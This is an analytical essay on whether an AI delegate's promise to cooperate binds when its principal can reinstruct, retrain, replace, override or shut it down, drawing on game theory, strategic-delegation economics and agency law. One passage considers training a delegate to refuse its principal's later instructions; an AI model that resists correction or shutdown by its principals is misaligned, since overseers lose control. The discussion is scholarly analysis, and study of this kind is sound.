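# Revocable delegation and the credibility of AI delegates' commitments to cooperate

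## How a changeable delegate weakens a promise to cooperate

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The counterpart is the other party to the deal, who must decide whether to rely on the delegate. A delegate is one kind of AI agent, a term that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses for systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended settings, such as making phone calls or buying goods online.

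In many deals one side performs first and trusts the other to perform later. The side that goes first wants a credible commitment, meaning a promise it has good reason to expect the other will keep. Chan and colleagues call the inability to make credible commitments a key reason why rational parties sometimes fail to cooperate. An AI delegate may have a settled disposition to keep its word and show this convincingly while it negotiates, but its principal can usually still reinstruct, retrain, replace, overrule or switch off the delegate before the promised act falls due. A revocation is any change by which the principal stops the disposition the delegate showed from governing that act. A counterpart who knows that the principal can revoke has reason to discount what the delegate shows.

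### The delivery game

A furniture maker needs ten thousand steel brackets cut to its own drawing, and a metalworks can cut them. Both firms negotiate through AI systems, which agree that the metalworks will deliver in March and the furniture maker's system will release the payment thirty days later. The furniture maker is the principal, its AI system is the delegate, and the metalworks is the counterpart. The metalworks has a delegate too, but it doesn't affect the problem, because the metalworks performs first and nobody has to trust it for anything afterwards. Suppose, for now, that no court, deposit or hope of further orders backs the deal.

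The deal can end in three ways, with these values to each side:

| Outcome | Counterpart | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| No delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery and payment | 3 | 3 |
| Delivery without payment | 0 | 5 |

Without a deal, the metalworks fills its machines with ordinary work and the furniture maker buys standard brackets, an outcome worth 1 to each. If the metalworks delivers and isn't paid, it has lost the steel and the machine time, and the brackets fit nobody else's furniture.

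Let *p* be the metalworks' estimate of the chance that it will be paid if it delivers. Delivering is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, and not delivering is worth 1, so the metalworks delivers only if *p* is at least 1/3.

Once the brackets are in the warehouse, the furniture maker gets 3 if it lets the delegate pay and 5 if it revokes. If the metalworks knows that the furniture maker is free to revoke and cares only about these values, it puts *p* at zero and keeps its brackets. The furniture maker then ends with 1 instead of 3. Both companies would have been better off if the furniture maker had not been able to revoke.

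The threshold is only one third because payment is worth much more to the metalworks than ordinary work. If payment were worth 1.25, against the same 1 for ordinary work, the metalworks would need a chance of payment of at least 4/5, so trades with thin margins need far more trust. The threshold matters only when the counterpart is unsure what the principal will do. If at least one furniture maker in three would leave its delegate alone, and the metalworks cannot tell which, it still does well to deliver to all of them. A changeable delegate lowers *p*, but it ends the trade only if *p* falls below the threshold.

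### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) responded to Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who grants that making an agreement can be rational but asks why keeping it should be. Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever serves him best at the moment of choice. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit her more, and defects against the rest.

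A far-sighted egoist may also keep promises, for the sake of future business, but a constrained maximizer is bound even without that incentive. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, shows the difference with a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. If two players repeat it a known number of times, either type may cooperate early on. In the last round, with no future business to protect, only the constrained maximizer still cooperates, provided she expects the other player to be one too.

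On McClennen's reading, a self-interested person benefits from such a disposition through the opportunities it opens, since the choices themselves leave her worse off. In the delivery game, the furniture maker gives up 2 when it pays. But if the metalworks can see that the furniture maker will pay, the furniture maker gets the brackets and ends with 3, while a visible cheat ends with 1.

This argument depends on the disposition being visible. Someone who looked like a payer but was a cheat would do better still, an objection that Parfit (2001) restates in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Gauthier answered in 1986 that people are "translucent". Others cannot read their dispositions with certainty but can do better than guesswork, and a cheat will sometimes give himself away while negotiating.

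The delivery game shows how much translucency the answer needs. Suppose the metalworks delivers when it believes the other firm is a payer, and only then. Let *a* be the chance that it recognises a true payer, and *b* the chance that it mistakes a cheat for one. A payer's expected payoff is 3*a* + 1(1 − *a*) = 1 + 2*a*, and a cheat's is 5*b* + 1(1 − *b*) = 1 + 4*b*. Paying is the better disposition only if *a* is more than twice *b*. If the metalworks is equally good at spotting both types, it must be right more than two-thirds of the time.

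*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) also gives a threshold for the party that risks exploitation. If being exploited is worth zero, a cooperator's chance of detecting a cheat, multiplied by the value of cooperation, must exceed the value of mutual defection. With the delivery game's payoffs of 3 and 1, the chance of detection must again be more than one third. The article adds that each side's ability to read the other must be common knowledge, a requirement Gauthier had understated. A furniture maker that thinks the metalworks can't read it has no reason to become honest, even if the metalworks can.

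Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, argues that Gauthier's argument fails even for fully transparent agents, where it should be strongest. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that it works only for a single reasoner who enters a population of simple rule-followers, since other reasoners would be choosing their dispositions too. Parfit reports that Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive one another, which Parfit thinks the argument needs. These criticisms leave a conditional claim that is enough for the present purpose: having a disposition can benefit an agent if others can see it well enough and it lasts until the time to perform.

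### What delegation changes

The second "if" was already a problem when the only agents considered were human. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) considers a player who moves second. Before the first player moves, she benefits from being a constrained maximizer. Once the first player has cooperated, she no longer benefits from that disposition, and the same reasoning that led her to acquire it now favors dropping it. If both players know she can drop it, it gives the first player no assurance. Parfit makes the same point about promises. Being trustworthy benefits us while we negotiate, but it would often be better for us to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break our word.

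One reply, in the human case, is that people cannot drop their character for an afternoon and resume it in the evening. Parfit doubts that this is true in the sense Gauthier needs, but it has some force, because a person who has spent years becoming reliable will find it hard to cheat on a particular occasion. The reply fails for an AI delegate, because its dispositions are stored in files and settings that someone with the password can change.

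The more important change is that one party now has the disposition and another has the power to drop it. MacIntosh offers two readings of what a constrained maximizer has acquired. It might be a mechanism that forces her to cooperate whatever she wants at the time, such as a hypnotic compulsion or a dead man's switch. Or it might be a new preference, so that she now wants, on balance, to cooperate with those who want the same. MacIntosh favours the second reading because someone who prefers to pay has no reason to get rid of that preference. Neither reading makes the furniture maker's promise credible. If the delegate is a mechanism, its owner can switch it off. If the delegate truly prefers to pay its debts, that doesn't change the preference of the furniture maker, which still prefers 5 to 3.

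Delegation also reverses the main support for Gauthier's argument, which is that honesty brings more benefit the better others can read a disposition. Suppose the furniture maker uses an honest delegate and revokes it after delivery. The metalworks still recognises the delegate as a payer with chance *a*, and correctly, since the delegate is one. The furniture maker can then expect 5*a* + 1(1 − *a*), or 1 + 4*a*, compared with 1 + 2*a* if it leaves the delegate alone. Revoking does better whenever *a* is above zero, and its lead grows as the delegate becomes easier to read, reaching 5 against 3 when the delegate is perfectly readable. This lasts only while the metalworks believes what it sees. Once it works out that the furniture maker can revoke the delegate, it stops delivering, and both firms get 1 again.

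So the metalworks needs two estimates, where Gauthier's cooperators needed one. Call *q* the chance that the delegate is disposed to pay and *r* the chance that someone revokes it before it does. If a revoked delegate never pays, the chance of payment is *q*(1 − *r*). A metalworks that is 90 per cent sure of the delegate can accept a revocation risk of up to about 63 per cent in the delivery game as it stands. On the thin-margin deal, where the chance of payment must be at least 4/5, it can accept a risk of only one in nine. Better tests of the delegate raise *q* but do not change *r*. Economists have studied related problems as strategic delegation, and some of their results are less favourable than this one.

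### Ways to revoke a delegate

The furniture maker can keep the money in several ways, which differ in who can carry them out and in what the metalworks might notice.

The easiest way to change a delegate is to give it new instructions. A delegate built on a language model follows standing instructions that the deploying firm writes, and anyone at the furniture maker with access to them can add a line telling the delegate to hold all payments to the metalworks. This takes a minute and doesn't change the model. The metalworks won't see the change unless it questions the delegate again, and whoever added the line may also have told the delegate how to answer. The line could also have been there from the start, worded to take effect only after delivery.

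Retraining is a deeper change because it alters the numerical weights that produce the model's behaviour. A principal that holds a copy of the weights can retrain the model itself, but one that rents the model needs the developer or the developer's fine-tuning service. Retraining takes data, computing time and some skill, and it can make the delegate worse at other things it does well. The retrained delegate has the same name and address, and very likely the same manner, so the metalworks could find the change only by repeating its tests after the retraining and before shipping.

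The furniture maker's own technical staff can replace the delegate without asking anyone, by redirecting traffic to a different model behind the same account. A sudden change of style might reveal the replacement to the counterpart, but firms often change models for ordinary reasons. Certificates that vouch for an agent's properties are not enough on their own to solve this problem. Chan and colleagues list as an open research question how a counterpart could verify that a certificate belongs to the particular running agent it is dealing with. They also warn that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it operates, so a delegate could stop matching its certificate even if nobody has revoked anything.

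A principal can override a single act without changing the delegate. Chan and colleagues describe "oversight layers", which monitor an agent and let a person or a trusted automated system step in, for instance by rejecting an action. These layers are meant to protect users, who would want to stop an agent that an attacker had tricked into emptying a bank account. But they can also stop an honest payment. If the delegate orders the transfer and a manager rejects it, any test of the delegate, before or after, would still find that it pays faithfully. Chan and colleagues also discuss "rollbacks", which void what an agent has already done. A payment that the principal can reverse is worth less to the metalworks than an irreversible one.

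This makes oversight awkward to advertise. Chan and colleagues list an agent's degree of autonomy among the facts a certificate might state, and they suggest that regular human oversight could make an agent more trustworthy, though not necessarily. For the metalworks, oversight has both a benefit and a drawback, because a reviewer who may catch the delegate's mistakes can also block the payment.

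Shutting a delegate down is the crudest way to stop it from keeping a promise, and the hardest to rule out. Chan and colleagues raise shutdown as a limit on one kind of commitment device, an arrangement meant to enforce a promise. Even if the device modifies an agent's weights so that it will take the promised action, the user can shut the agent down. Anyone who controls the machine or the account can do this. The metalworks would notice that the delegate had gone silent, but not until April, when the brackets would already have been in the furniture maker's warehouse for a month.

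That difference in timing matters more than the difference in method. In the delivery game, noticing a revocation helps the metalworks only if it notices before the lorry leaves, and a principal that means to cheat has no reason to revoke that early. Evidence found later can't save this deal, though it may help in court or warn the next supplier.

### When the developer changes the delegate

Some changes to a delegate come from the developer of its underlying model rather than from either firm. Many principals rent the model from a developer that runs it on its own machines and decides how long to keep serving it. Developers withdraw older models as they release new ones, and they also update models that remain on offer. Customers that would rather keep the old version usually have to switch anyway.

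Suppose the developer announces in February that it will retire the furniture maker's model on 10 April, and the payment is due on 15 April. The furniture maker intends to pay, but the delegate whose disposition the metalworks examined will no longer exist on that day. A successor or a clerk will handle the payment, and the metalworks has examined neither. This is not strictly a revocation, since the principal did not choose it, but it raises *r* in the same way. If the notice is public, the metalworks may at least learn of the retirement in time.

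An honest principal can repair the damage by telling the successor to pay. But once the delegate that signed has been retired, the metalworks is relying on the furniture maker's word, as it would have without a delegate. The risk of a retirement before payment is small over a thirty-day term, but a delegate that signs a supply contract lasting several years will almost certainly be gone before the last payment.

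A principal can remove the developer's control over its delegate by running an open-weights model on its own machines. Nobody can then retire the delegate without the principal's consent. But the principal also gains every other power on the list, including the power to retrain the model in private, so the counterpart has exchanged a risk from the developer for a larger one from the principal.

### What a binding commitment requires

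A delegate's promise binds only if the counterpart can tell what the delegate will do, the disposition the counterpart has seen determines how the delegate acts, and nobody can easily change that disposition between the promise and the act.

Translucency helps only with the first condition. Even if the metalworks reads the delegate's disposition perfectly, it goes unpaid if a manager rejects the transfer or shuts the delegate down. The second condition then fails, because the disposition does not determine whether the payment is made. New instructions, retraining and replacement break the third condition, because a different disposition then governs the payment. Common knowledge matters here too. A furniture maker that has locked its delegate gains nothing if the metalworks does not know about the lock, since the metalworks decides based on what it believes. The proposed remedies (contract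 law, hardware that attests to the code it runs, code kept out of the principal's reach, and reputation) address different conditions, and none of them obviously meets all three.

In the delivery game, revoking is cheap if it costs the principal less than 2. If the cost is *k*, the principal ends with 5 − *k* when it revokes and 3 when it pays, so it has no reason to revoke once *k* reaches 2. A lower cost does not stop a principal that cares only about the money, though it may stop one that also has some scruples.

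The cost of revoking also has to grow with the size of the deal, and technical costs mostly do not. If one unit in the game is worth €10,000, the furniture maker gains €20,000 by revoking, so a quiet retraining that costs €5,000 is well worth it. On a deal a tenth of the size, the gain would be €2,000 and the furniture maker would leave the delegate alone. But a single retraining can cover every unpaid invoice at once, so ten such small deals falling due in the same month would bring the gain back to €20,000. The cost of altering a delegate therefore protects small promises that fall due at different times, and gives the least protection where the counterpart has the most to lose.

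## The view that a changeable delegate commits nobody

Sceptics argue that a delegate adds nothing to its principal's own word if the principal can change it, however honest the delegate is and however well the counterpart can read it. Most of the case comes from economists who wrote about managers, lawyers and negotiators, long before anyone could bargain through a language model. They first observed that people can sometimes make a promise or threat believable by delegating it to someone else. The sceptical view grew out of the conditions under which this works.

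### Agents whose orders cannot change

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. But the buyer may be an agent whose board of directors has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, he must take $16,000 or lose the sale, unless he has already committed himself to a higher price.

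According to Schelling, an agent can make its principal's commitments more credible if its instructions are visibly hard or impossible to change, or if it has incentives of its own. A motor insurer, for example, can threaten to go to court more believably than the driver it covers because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Both advantages disappear if the principal can easily step back in. If a buyer's board could confer by telephone the same afternoon, the seller could hold out for more and wait for the board to change its mind.

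Schelling also saw that a contract may be a weak commitment. Suppose the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the third party declines, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Because the bet only transfers money between people, they can agree to cancel it if all of them can join the negotiation. To make the commitment hold, the buyer needs a third party who is hard to reach, or one whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

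### Delegates with different aims

Later economists modelled the idea formally. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, considered a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight. Once the newcomer is in, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so a monopolist that cares only about profit will accommodate, and the newcomer enters. But if the monopolist's owners leave the decision to managers who don't share their aims and would rather fight, and the newcomer knows this, the newcomer stays out and the owners earn more than they would have by accommodating it.

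Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who choose how far to reward their managers for profit and how far for sales. In an example using their equations, two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If one owner instead bases the manager's reward five-eighths on profit and three-eighths on sales, that manager makes 30 units. The rival, who knows about the reward, cuts back to 15, and the firms earn 450 and 225. If both owners set their managers' rewards to maximise their own firm's profit, each firm makes 24 units and earns 288, less than the 400 each would earn if neither rewarded sales. When firms compete on price instead, owners reward managers for keeping sales low, which encourages the rival to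 raise its price too.

An honest AI delegate in the delivery game would be a device of this kind. The furniture maker prefers the 5 it gets by not paying to the 3 it gets by paying, so it appoints a delegate that would rather pay, and ends up with 3 instead of 1. But the manager's unusual incentives change the rival's behaviour only because the rival knows about them and expects them to last. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, and they describe such contracts as "infrequently altered". The sceptical case relies on situations where the counterpart cannot see the contract or the people who signed it can change it.

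### Contracts the counterpart cannot see

A set of plans is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own plan. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still commit the principal who signed it. He found that hidden contracts add no Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge both that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as motivating the agent and sharing risk, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

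In the delivery game, delivery followed by payment is not a Nash equilibrium, because the furniture maker would gain 2 by keeping the money instead. Hidden instructions to pay cannot change this, because the furniture maker could just as secretly give different instructions.

Katz thought that his conditions would typically fail in practice. When they do, terms that a principal wrote only to motivate the agent or to share risk can also commit the agent in dealings with outsiders. Similarly, a developer might train a model to keep its word because most customers want that, and the furniture maker that rents the model would then get an honest delegate without having asked for one. The metalworks could reasonably trust such a disposition more than one the furniture maker had arranged itself. But this only makes it more likely that the delegate started out honest. The furniture maker still writes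 the delegate's instructions, which the metalworks cannot see.

Access to the model would not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä thinks that advanced AI systems built by methods like today's may stay opaque to each other, and that a system able to interpret another's decisions may still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular bargain. Even a system that had rebuilt itself to be readable might first have secretly changed something relevant in its surroundings. The metalworks would face the same difficulty if it inspected the delegate but missed a rule in the furniture maker's payment software that blocks the transfer.

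Delegation may still work when the delegate's instructions are secret, if the counterpart can see that the principal has hired somebody. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, describe a bargaining game with a low and a high offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder $1. If she accepts the high one, the amounts are reversed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. If she plays for herself, she will accept the low offer. But if she pays for a delegate, the proposer may reason that nobody would spend money on an agent just to collect the same dollar. The proposer then infers that the delegate probably has orders to refuse a low offer, and makes the high one.

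This inference is unlikely to help the metalworks. Firms use AI delegates to save staff time, so the use of one is little evidence of what orders it has been given. If the metalworks did ship, the furniture maker's most profitable secret order would be to withhold payment, so inferring that the furniture maker had a profitable plan would not reassure the metalworks. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal and the delegate cannot renegotiate once the game has begun.

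### Contracts the parties can rewrite

A contract with an agent commits the principal by making the agent do something that the principal would not choose when the time came. If that time comes, the principal and the agent would together be better off ignoring the contract, so they can write a new one and share the gain. A counterpart who foresees this will disregard the original contract, even if it knows all the terms.

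If players can freely rewrite their delegates, only subgame-perfect outcomes survive. An outcome is subgame-perfect if it comes from plans that remain best for each player from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. This requirement rules out any Nash equilibrium that rests on a threat its maker would abandon if someone tested it. In the delivery game, the furniture maker would keep the money once it had the brackets, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is no delivery.

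Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, analyze an ultimatum game that separates the effects of secrecy and rewriting. A proposer makes a low or a high offer, and a responder accepts or refuses. The responder gets 1 from accepting the low offer, 3 from accepting the high one and 0 from refusing the low one. The proposer likes it best when she accepts the low offer and least when she refuses. When she plays for herself, she accepts either offer, so the proposer offers low and she gets 1.

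She wants to bind herself to refuse a low offer, so she signs a contract with an outsider that sets what she will pay him at the end of the game. She plays for herself, but the main results are the same if the outsider plays for her, as a delegate would. The outsider signs only if he expects a certain fee, which can be set at 1 for simplicity.

**A visible contract that nobody can change.** She agrees to pay the outsider 1 if she refuses a low offer or accepts a high one, and 3 otherwise. After a low offer, refusing leaves her with −1 and accepting leaves her with 1 − 3 = −2, so she refuses. The proposer can see this and offers high. She accepts and ends with 3 − 1 = 2, more than the 1 she would have had without the contract.

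If the contract is hidden and nobody can change it, a high offer and a low offer can both be equilibria, depending on what the proposer expects. If he expects a tough contract, he makes a high offer, and the responder would have gained nothing by signing a softer one, because she never has to carry out her threat. If he expects her to accept anything, he makes a low offer and she accepts it.

In this case, the responder and the outsider can rewrite their contract after the offer. The proposer offers low despite the tough contract. If the responder refused, she would have −1 and the outsider 1, for a total of 0. Accepting would raise the total to 1. So they sign a new contract under which she accepts and pays the outsider 1.5. This leaves her with −0.5, and each of them is better off by 0.5 than if she had refused. The proposer knew they would do this, so the original contract had no effect,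 whether or not the proposer could see it.

Suppose the responder and the outsider can rewrite their contract, but the outsider cannot see the proposer's offer. The contract can then depend only on the responder's reply. She pays the outsider 1 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses. After a high offer, she accepts and keeps 2. After a low offer, she gets 0 either way, and in this equilibrium she refuses. She and the outsider would each gain 0.5 if they agreed that she would accept the low offer and pay him 0.5. But the outsider assumes that the offer was high, in which case she would accept and pay him 1 anyway, so he takes her proposal as an attempt to cut his fee and rejects it. Her threat to refuse a low offer therefore remains credible, and the proposer offers high.

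Hidden moves don't always protect a commitment. In a second game from Gerratana and Koçkesen, the responder tries to bind herself to the same action whatever the first player does, so the outsider expects the same fee in every case. If she offers him half a unit more to release her, he can accept without knowing what the first player did, and the commitment fails. In the ultimatum game, his ignorance protected the contract only because he could not tell whether the new terms were good for him.

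The delivery game gives less favourable results than the ultimatum game under the same four arrangements:

| Contract between principal and delegate | Ultimatum game | Delivery game |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and fixed | High offer | Delivery and payment |
| Hidden and fixed | High or low offer | No delivery |
| Open to rewriting | Low offer | No delivery |
| Open to rewriting, with the first move hidden from one party | High offer possible | No delivery |

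The cases differ because the responder makes a threat and the furniture maker makes a promise. The responder never has to carry out a threat that works, but the furniture maker has to pay when its promise works, which leaves it 2 worse off than keeping the money. It therefore has a reason to give different secret orders even if everything goes as planned. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that hidden contracts can support only outcomes that were already Nash equilibria without them, which rules out delivery followed by payment. The hidden-move exception would be hard to use here in any case, because the furniture maker will see the ten thousand brackets arrive at its warehouse.

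### An AI delegate does not have to agree

In the renegotiation argument, the principal needs the agent's agreement to change the contract. Suppose the furniture maker had employed a human purchasing agent whose contract gave her a bonus for paying suppliers on time. After the delivery, withholding payment is worth 2 to the firm. If she would break her word for 0.5, the firm can offer her 1 and both of them gain. If she would want at least 3, they can't agree on a price, and her contract stands. The metalworks could then rely on her, partly because bribing her would cost the firm more than it would gain.

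A firm can often dismiss such an agent or overrule her, so her consent is less of an obstacle in practice than in the models. But the firm may still owe her what it promised in the contract, and it has to find someone else to cancel the payment. She might also tell the metalworks what happened.

With an AI delegate, the furniture maker doesn't need to find a price. It can add an instruction or switch to another model, however strongly the delegate prefers to pay. The only remaining obstacle is the technical and practical difficulty of revocation. The renegotiation argument is therefore stronger for AI, because the owner can change the delegate whenever doing so benefits the owner, whereas a human agent and her principal change a contract when the change benefits them jointly.

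This also removes an exception that applies to people. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) found that renegotiable contracts can commit a player in some games where the two parties cannot transfer utility to each other. If the furniture maker cannot compensate its agent for losing her good name, she has no reason to release it from the contract. It may also be impossible to compensate an AI delegate, but its principal does not need to.

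A firm could try to give the delegate the power to refuse by training it to reject any later instruction to withhold payment. This would stop a manager who only knows how to type new instructions, but not one who can replace the model or turn it off. Chan and colleagues point out this weakness in devices that rely on modifying an agent's weights. To make the refusal credible, the furniture maker would also have to give up the power to replace the model or turn it off, and show the metalworks that it had done so.

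### Whether the delegate's disposition does any work

The sceptic can then pose a dilemma. Suppose the metalworks has good reason to expect payment even though the furniture maker can revoke its delegate. The furniture maker may be honest, or at least unwilling to cheat over this sum. Then the metalworks is relying on the furniture maker's own disposition, and could have done so if a clerk had negotiated the deal. Or the furniture maker may be dishonest, but a court would make it pay, or it would lose a deposit if it didn't. Then the metalworks is relying on the court or the deposit. The sceptic concludes that the delegate's wish to keep its word contributes nothing in either case.

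The commitment devices that Chan and colleagues give as examples all work from outside the agent. They mention escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which people pledge money to a project on condition that enough others do the same. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when set conditions are met, could likewise pay the metalworks without relying on an honest delegate.

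A simple way to test whether the delegate's honesty makes a difference is to replace the delegate with software that has no dispositions and just carries out the furniture maker's latest instructions. If the metalworks would be just as likely to get its money, the delegate's honesty made no difference. This would be the case with a large enough deposit, because the furniture maker would tell the software to pay.

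The result of the test is different when the outside device works by fixing the delegate in place. Suppose the furniture maker locks its delegate and its payment account so that nobody can interfere with either until the end of April. The lock prevents revocation, but whether the metalworks gets paid still depends on what the delegate does. If the delegate is a cheat, the lock only guarantees that it will be able to cheat. In the earlier formula for the chance of payment, *q*(1 − *r*), the lock reduces *r*, the risk of revocation, while *q* depends on the delegate's honesty. The sceptic is right that honesty alone cannot make the commitment credible, but this arrangement needs honesty as well as the lock.

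The other half of the dilemma also omits the case in which the furniture maker is neither honest nor under outside pressure, but still does not revoke. Its managers may not follow individual invoices, or may not think the money worth the trouble. The delegate then pays because it is disposed to, whereas a dishonest delegate would have kept the money. Here the delegate's disposition does make a difference, though only because its owner is inattentive or finds revocation inconvenient. The best replies to the sceptical view are about how often that will happen.

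### How far obstacles to revocation help

Economists have found several settings in which contracts keep some of their force even though the parties can rewrite them. In Dewatripont (1988), as Gerratana and Koçkesen describe it, a firm signs a contract with a labour union, and a possible competitor sees the contract before deciding whether to enter the firm's market. The union can propose new terms after that decision, but by then the firm has learned something about its situation that the union doesn't know. This gap in knowledge makes the contract harder to undo, so it may still keep the competitor out.

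Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied two principals whose agents play against each other, where each agent knows something its own principal does not. The principals announce contracts publicly and can then renegotiate them in secret. An announcement can still commit a principal, depending on how the agents' actions affect each other (including whether one agent has reason to do more when the other does) and on how the rival agent's action affects the principal's welfare. The result therefore differs from market to market.

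A later article, *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015), gives more general results for games with private information. If the counterpart can see the contract, the second mover gets the best outcome available from a plan that her own incentives lead her to follow and that she and the third party would not want to renegotiate. Visible contracts therefore support more promises than hidden ones, but those promises must still survive renegotiation.

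These results show that a renegotiable contract can commit someone. They apply much less to AI delegates, because they all depend on two parties with different information struggling to agree on new terms, and the furniture maker can revoke its delegate without the delegate's agreement. The only ignorance that could still protect the metalworks is the furniture maker's own. A company whose delegate handles thousands of purchases may not know that a particular payment is due, but it can still cheat by telling the delegate to hold every payment for goods that have already arrived. It benefits from that order whichever suppliers have delivered, much as the outsider could accept a flat raise without knowing the first player's move.

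Speed is a more promising obstacle to revocation. Schelling gave the example of a messenger carrying an offer that expires before the distant principal can send new orders. AI delegates might create the same situation without the distance. If one delegate supplies data and the other pays for it a second later, no manager has time to intervene between the promise and the payment.

However, a manager who knows that such trades are coming can write the order to cheat beforehand, and software can automatically block a payment as fast as the delegate can make it. Speed therefore protects the counterpart only against a change of mind after the promise. As in Schelling's example, the counterpart must also be able to see that the principal can't reach the delegate in time, which is hard to show when the delegate runs on the principal's own computers. Many deals also can't be completed this fast.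 In the delivery game, the furniture maker has thirty days to act after the brackets arrive. Even if its delegate paid as soon as the lorry was unloaded, the furniture maker could change the delegate's instructions at any time during the journey.

The remaining reply is that retraining costs money. This does protect some small deals, but a principal who wants to back out will use the cheapest method available, and new instructions cost almost nothing. For the cost of retraining to make its commitment credible, the furniture maker would have to rule out every cheaper way of backing out, including blocking the payment by hand, and convince the metalworks that it had done so.

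## Binding the principal by contract and agency law

In the delivery game so far, the furniture maker could keep the money without answering to a court. Defenders of a legal solution drop that assumption. They can accept everything the sceptic says about the delegate, because in their view the metalworks never needed to trust it. They argue that the furniture maker made a contract through its software and owes the price whatever happens to that software later, including retraining in April or deletion.

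They are right about who owes the money. But when the metalworks decides whether to ship, it can count on that money only if it is likely to prove its claim and collect.

### The power and the right to revoke

Agency law covers people who act for others and can bind them in dealings with outsiders. Revocation here means that the principal withdraws an agent's authority to act for it, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in the delivery game. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) sets out the US rules, and courts often follow it although it isn't a statute.

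Suppose the furniture maker employs a human purchasing agent and promises in writing not to withdraw her authority before the end of the year, but withdraws it in April. Under the Restatement, her authority ends as soon as she has notice, despite any agreement between them. The firm has broken its contract and may owe her damages, but she can no longer act for it. Lawyers would say that the promise took away the firm's right to revoke her authority but not its power to do so.

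The main exception is a power given as security. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell a machine if the borrower doesn't repay. Such a power protects a property right or secures the performance of a duty, for the benefit of the holder or a third person. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the person who granted it cannot revoke it. It ends when the debt is settled, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it protects gives it up.

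A shareholder can also grant an irrevocable proxy, a power to vote her shares that she cannot withdraw. Delaware courts treat a proxy as irrevocable only if its wording is plain and the holder has a sufficient interest of his own in the matter. They are strict because the shareholder gives up the oversight she would have if she could revoke the proxy.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who haven't heard about a revocation. If the furniture maker's conduct gives the metalworks reason to believe that the purchasing agent acts for the furniture maker, she can bind it even after losing her actual authority. Her apparent authority lasts until the metalworks can no longer reasonably believe this. Singapore Law Watch explains that without such a rule, outsiders would have to make enquiries before dealing with an agent, and companies might have to pass formal resolutions, which would make trade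 slower and more expensive.

Some statutes protect outsiders until they actually know of the revocation. The California Civil Code, in *Termination of Agency* (2010 edition), has such a rule for genuine transactions with an agent, and the D.C. Council adopted one for powers of attorney. A supplier that overlooked an email announcing the revocation might win under such a rule even if it would lose under a test of reasonable belief.

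### Which of these rules fit software

An AI delegate isn't a legal person. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and business organisations, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Strictly speaking, then, the furniture maker never gave its delegate any authority and has none to withdraw. The delegate also can't hold a power given as security or an irrevocable proxy, because it owns nothing and nobody owes it anything, which leaves it with no interest for such a power to protect.

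The metalworks, however, is a legal person and could itself hold a power given as security. The furniture maker could authorise it to draw the price from a named bank account if the money has not arrived by 15 April. Because that power would secure a debt, the furniture maker could not legally revoke it, and changing the delegate would not affect it. The furniture maker could still empty the account before the metalworks draws on it, so the metalworks would also want the bank to freeze the balance.

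The reasoning behind apparent authority applies better to AI delegates. Suppose the furniture maker's managers decide on Monday that the delegate may no longer place orders, but nobody switches it off, and on Tuesday it orders the brackets. The metalworks can't know about Monday's decision, and the furniture maker caused the metalworks' mistake by leaving the delegate connected. That is a good reason to hold the furniture maker to the order, whether or not software can be an agent.

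But apparent authority protects beliefs about whom the delegate can bind, not about the delegate's character. If the furniture maker adds an instruction telling its delegate to withhold payments, the metalworks cannot use this doctrine to demand the delegate it thought it was dealing with.

Replacing a person with software also removes a possible defendant. Singapore Law Watch notes that a human agent who exceeds her authority is liable to the outsider for breach of her warranty of authority. The metalworks cannot sue a program, so if it can't hold the furniture maker liable, it has nobody else to sue for the missing authority.

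### Attributing automated contracts to their users

Legislators have mostly avoided these difficulties by asking whose act a system's output is. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a text for individual states to enact, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is just a computer program or other automated means, and under the drafters' comments, its actions count as those of the person who uses it.

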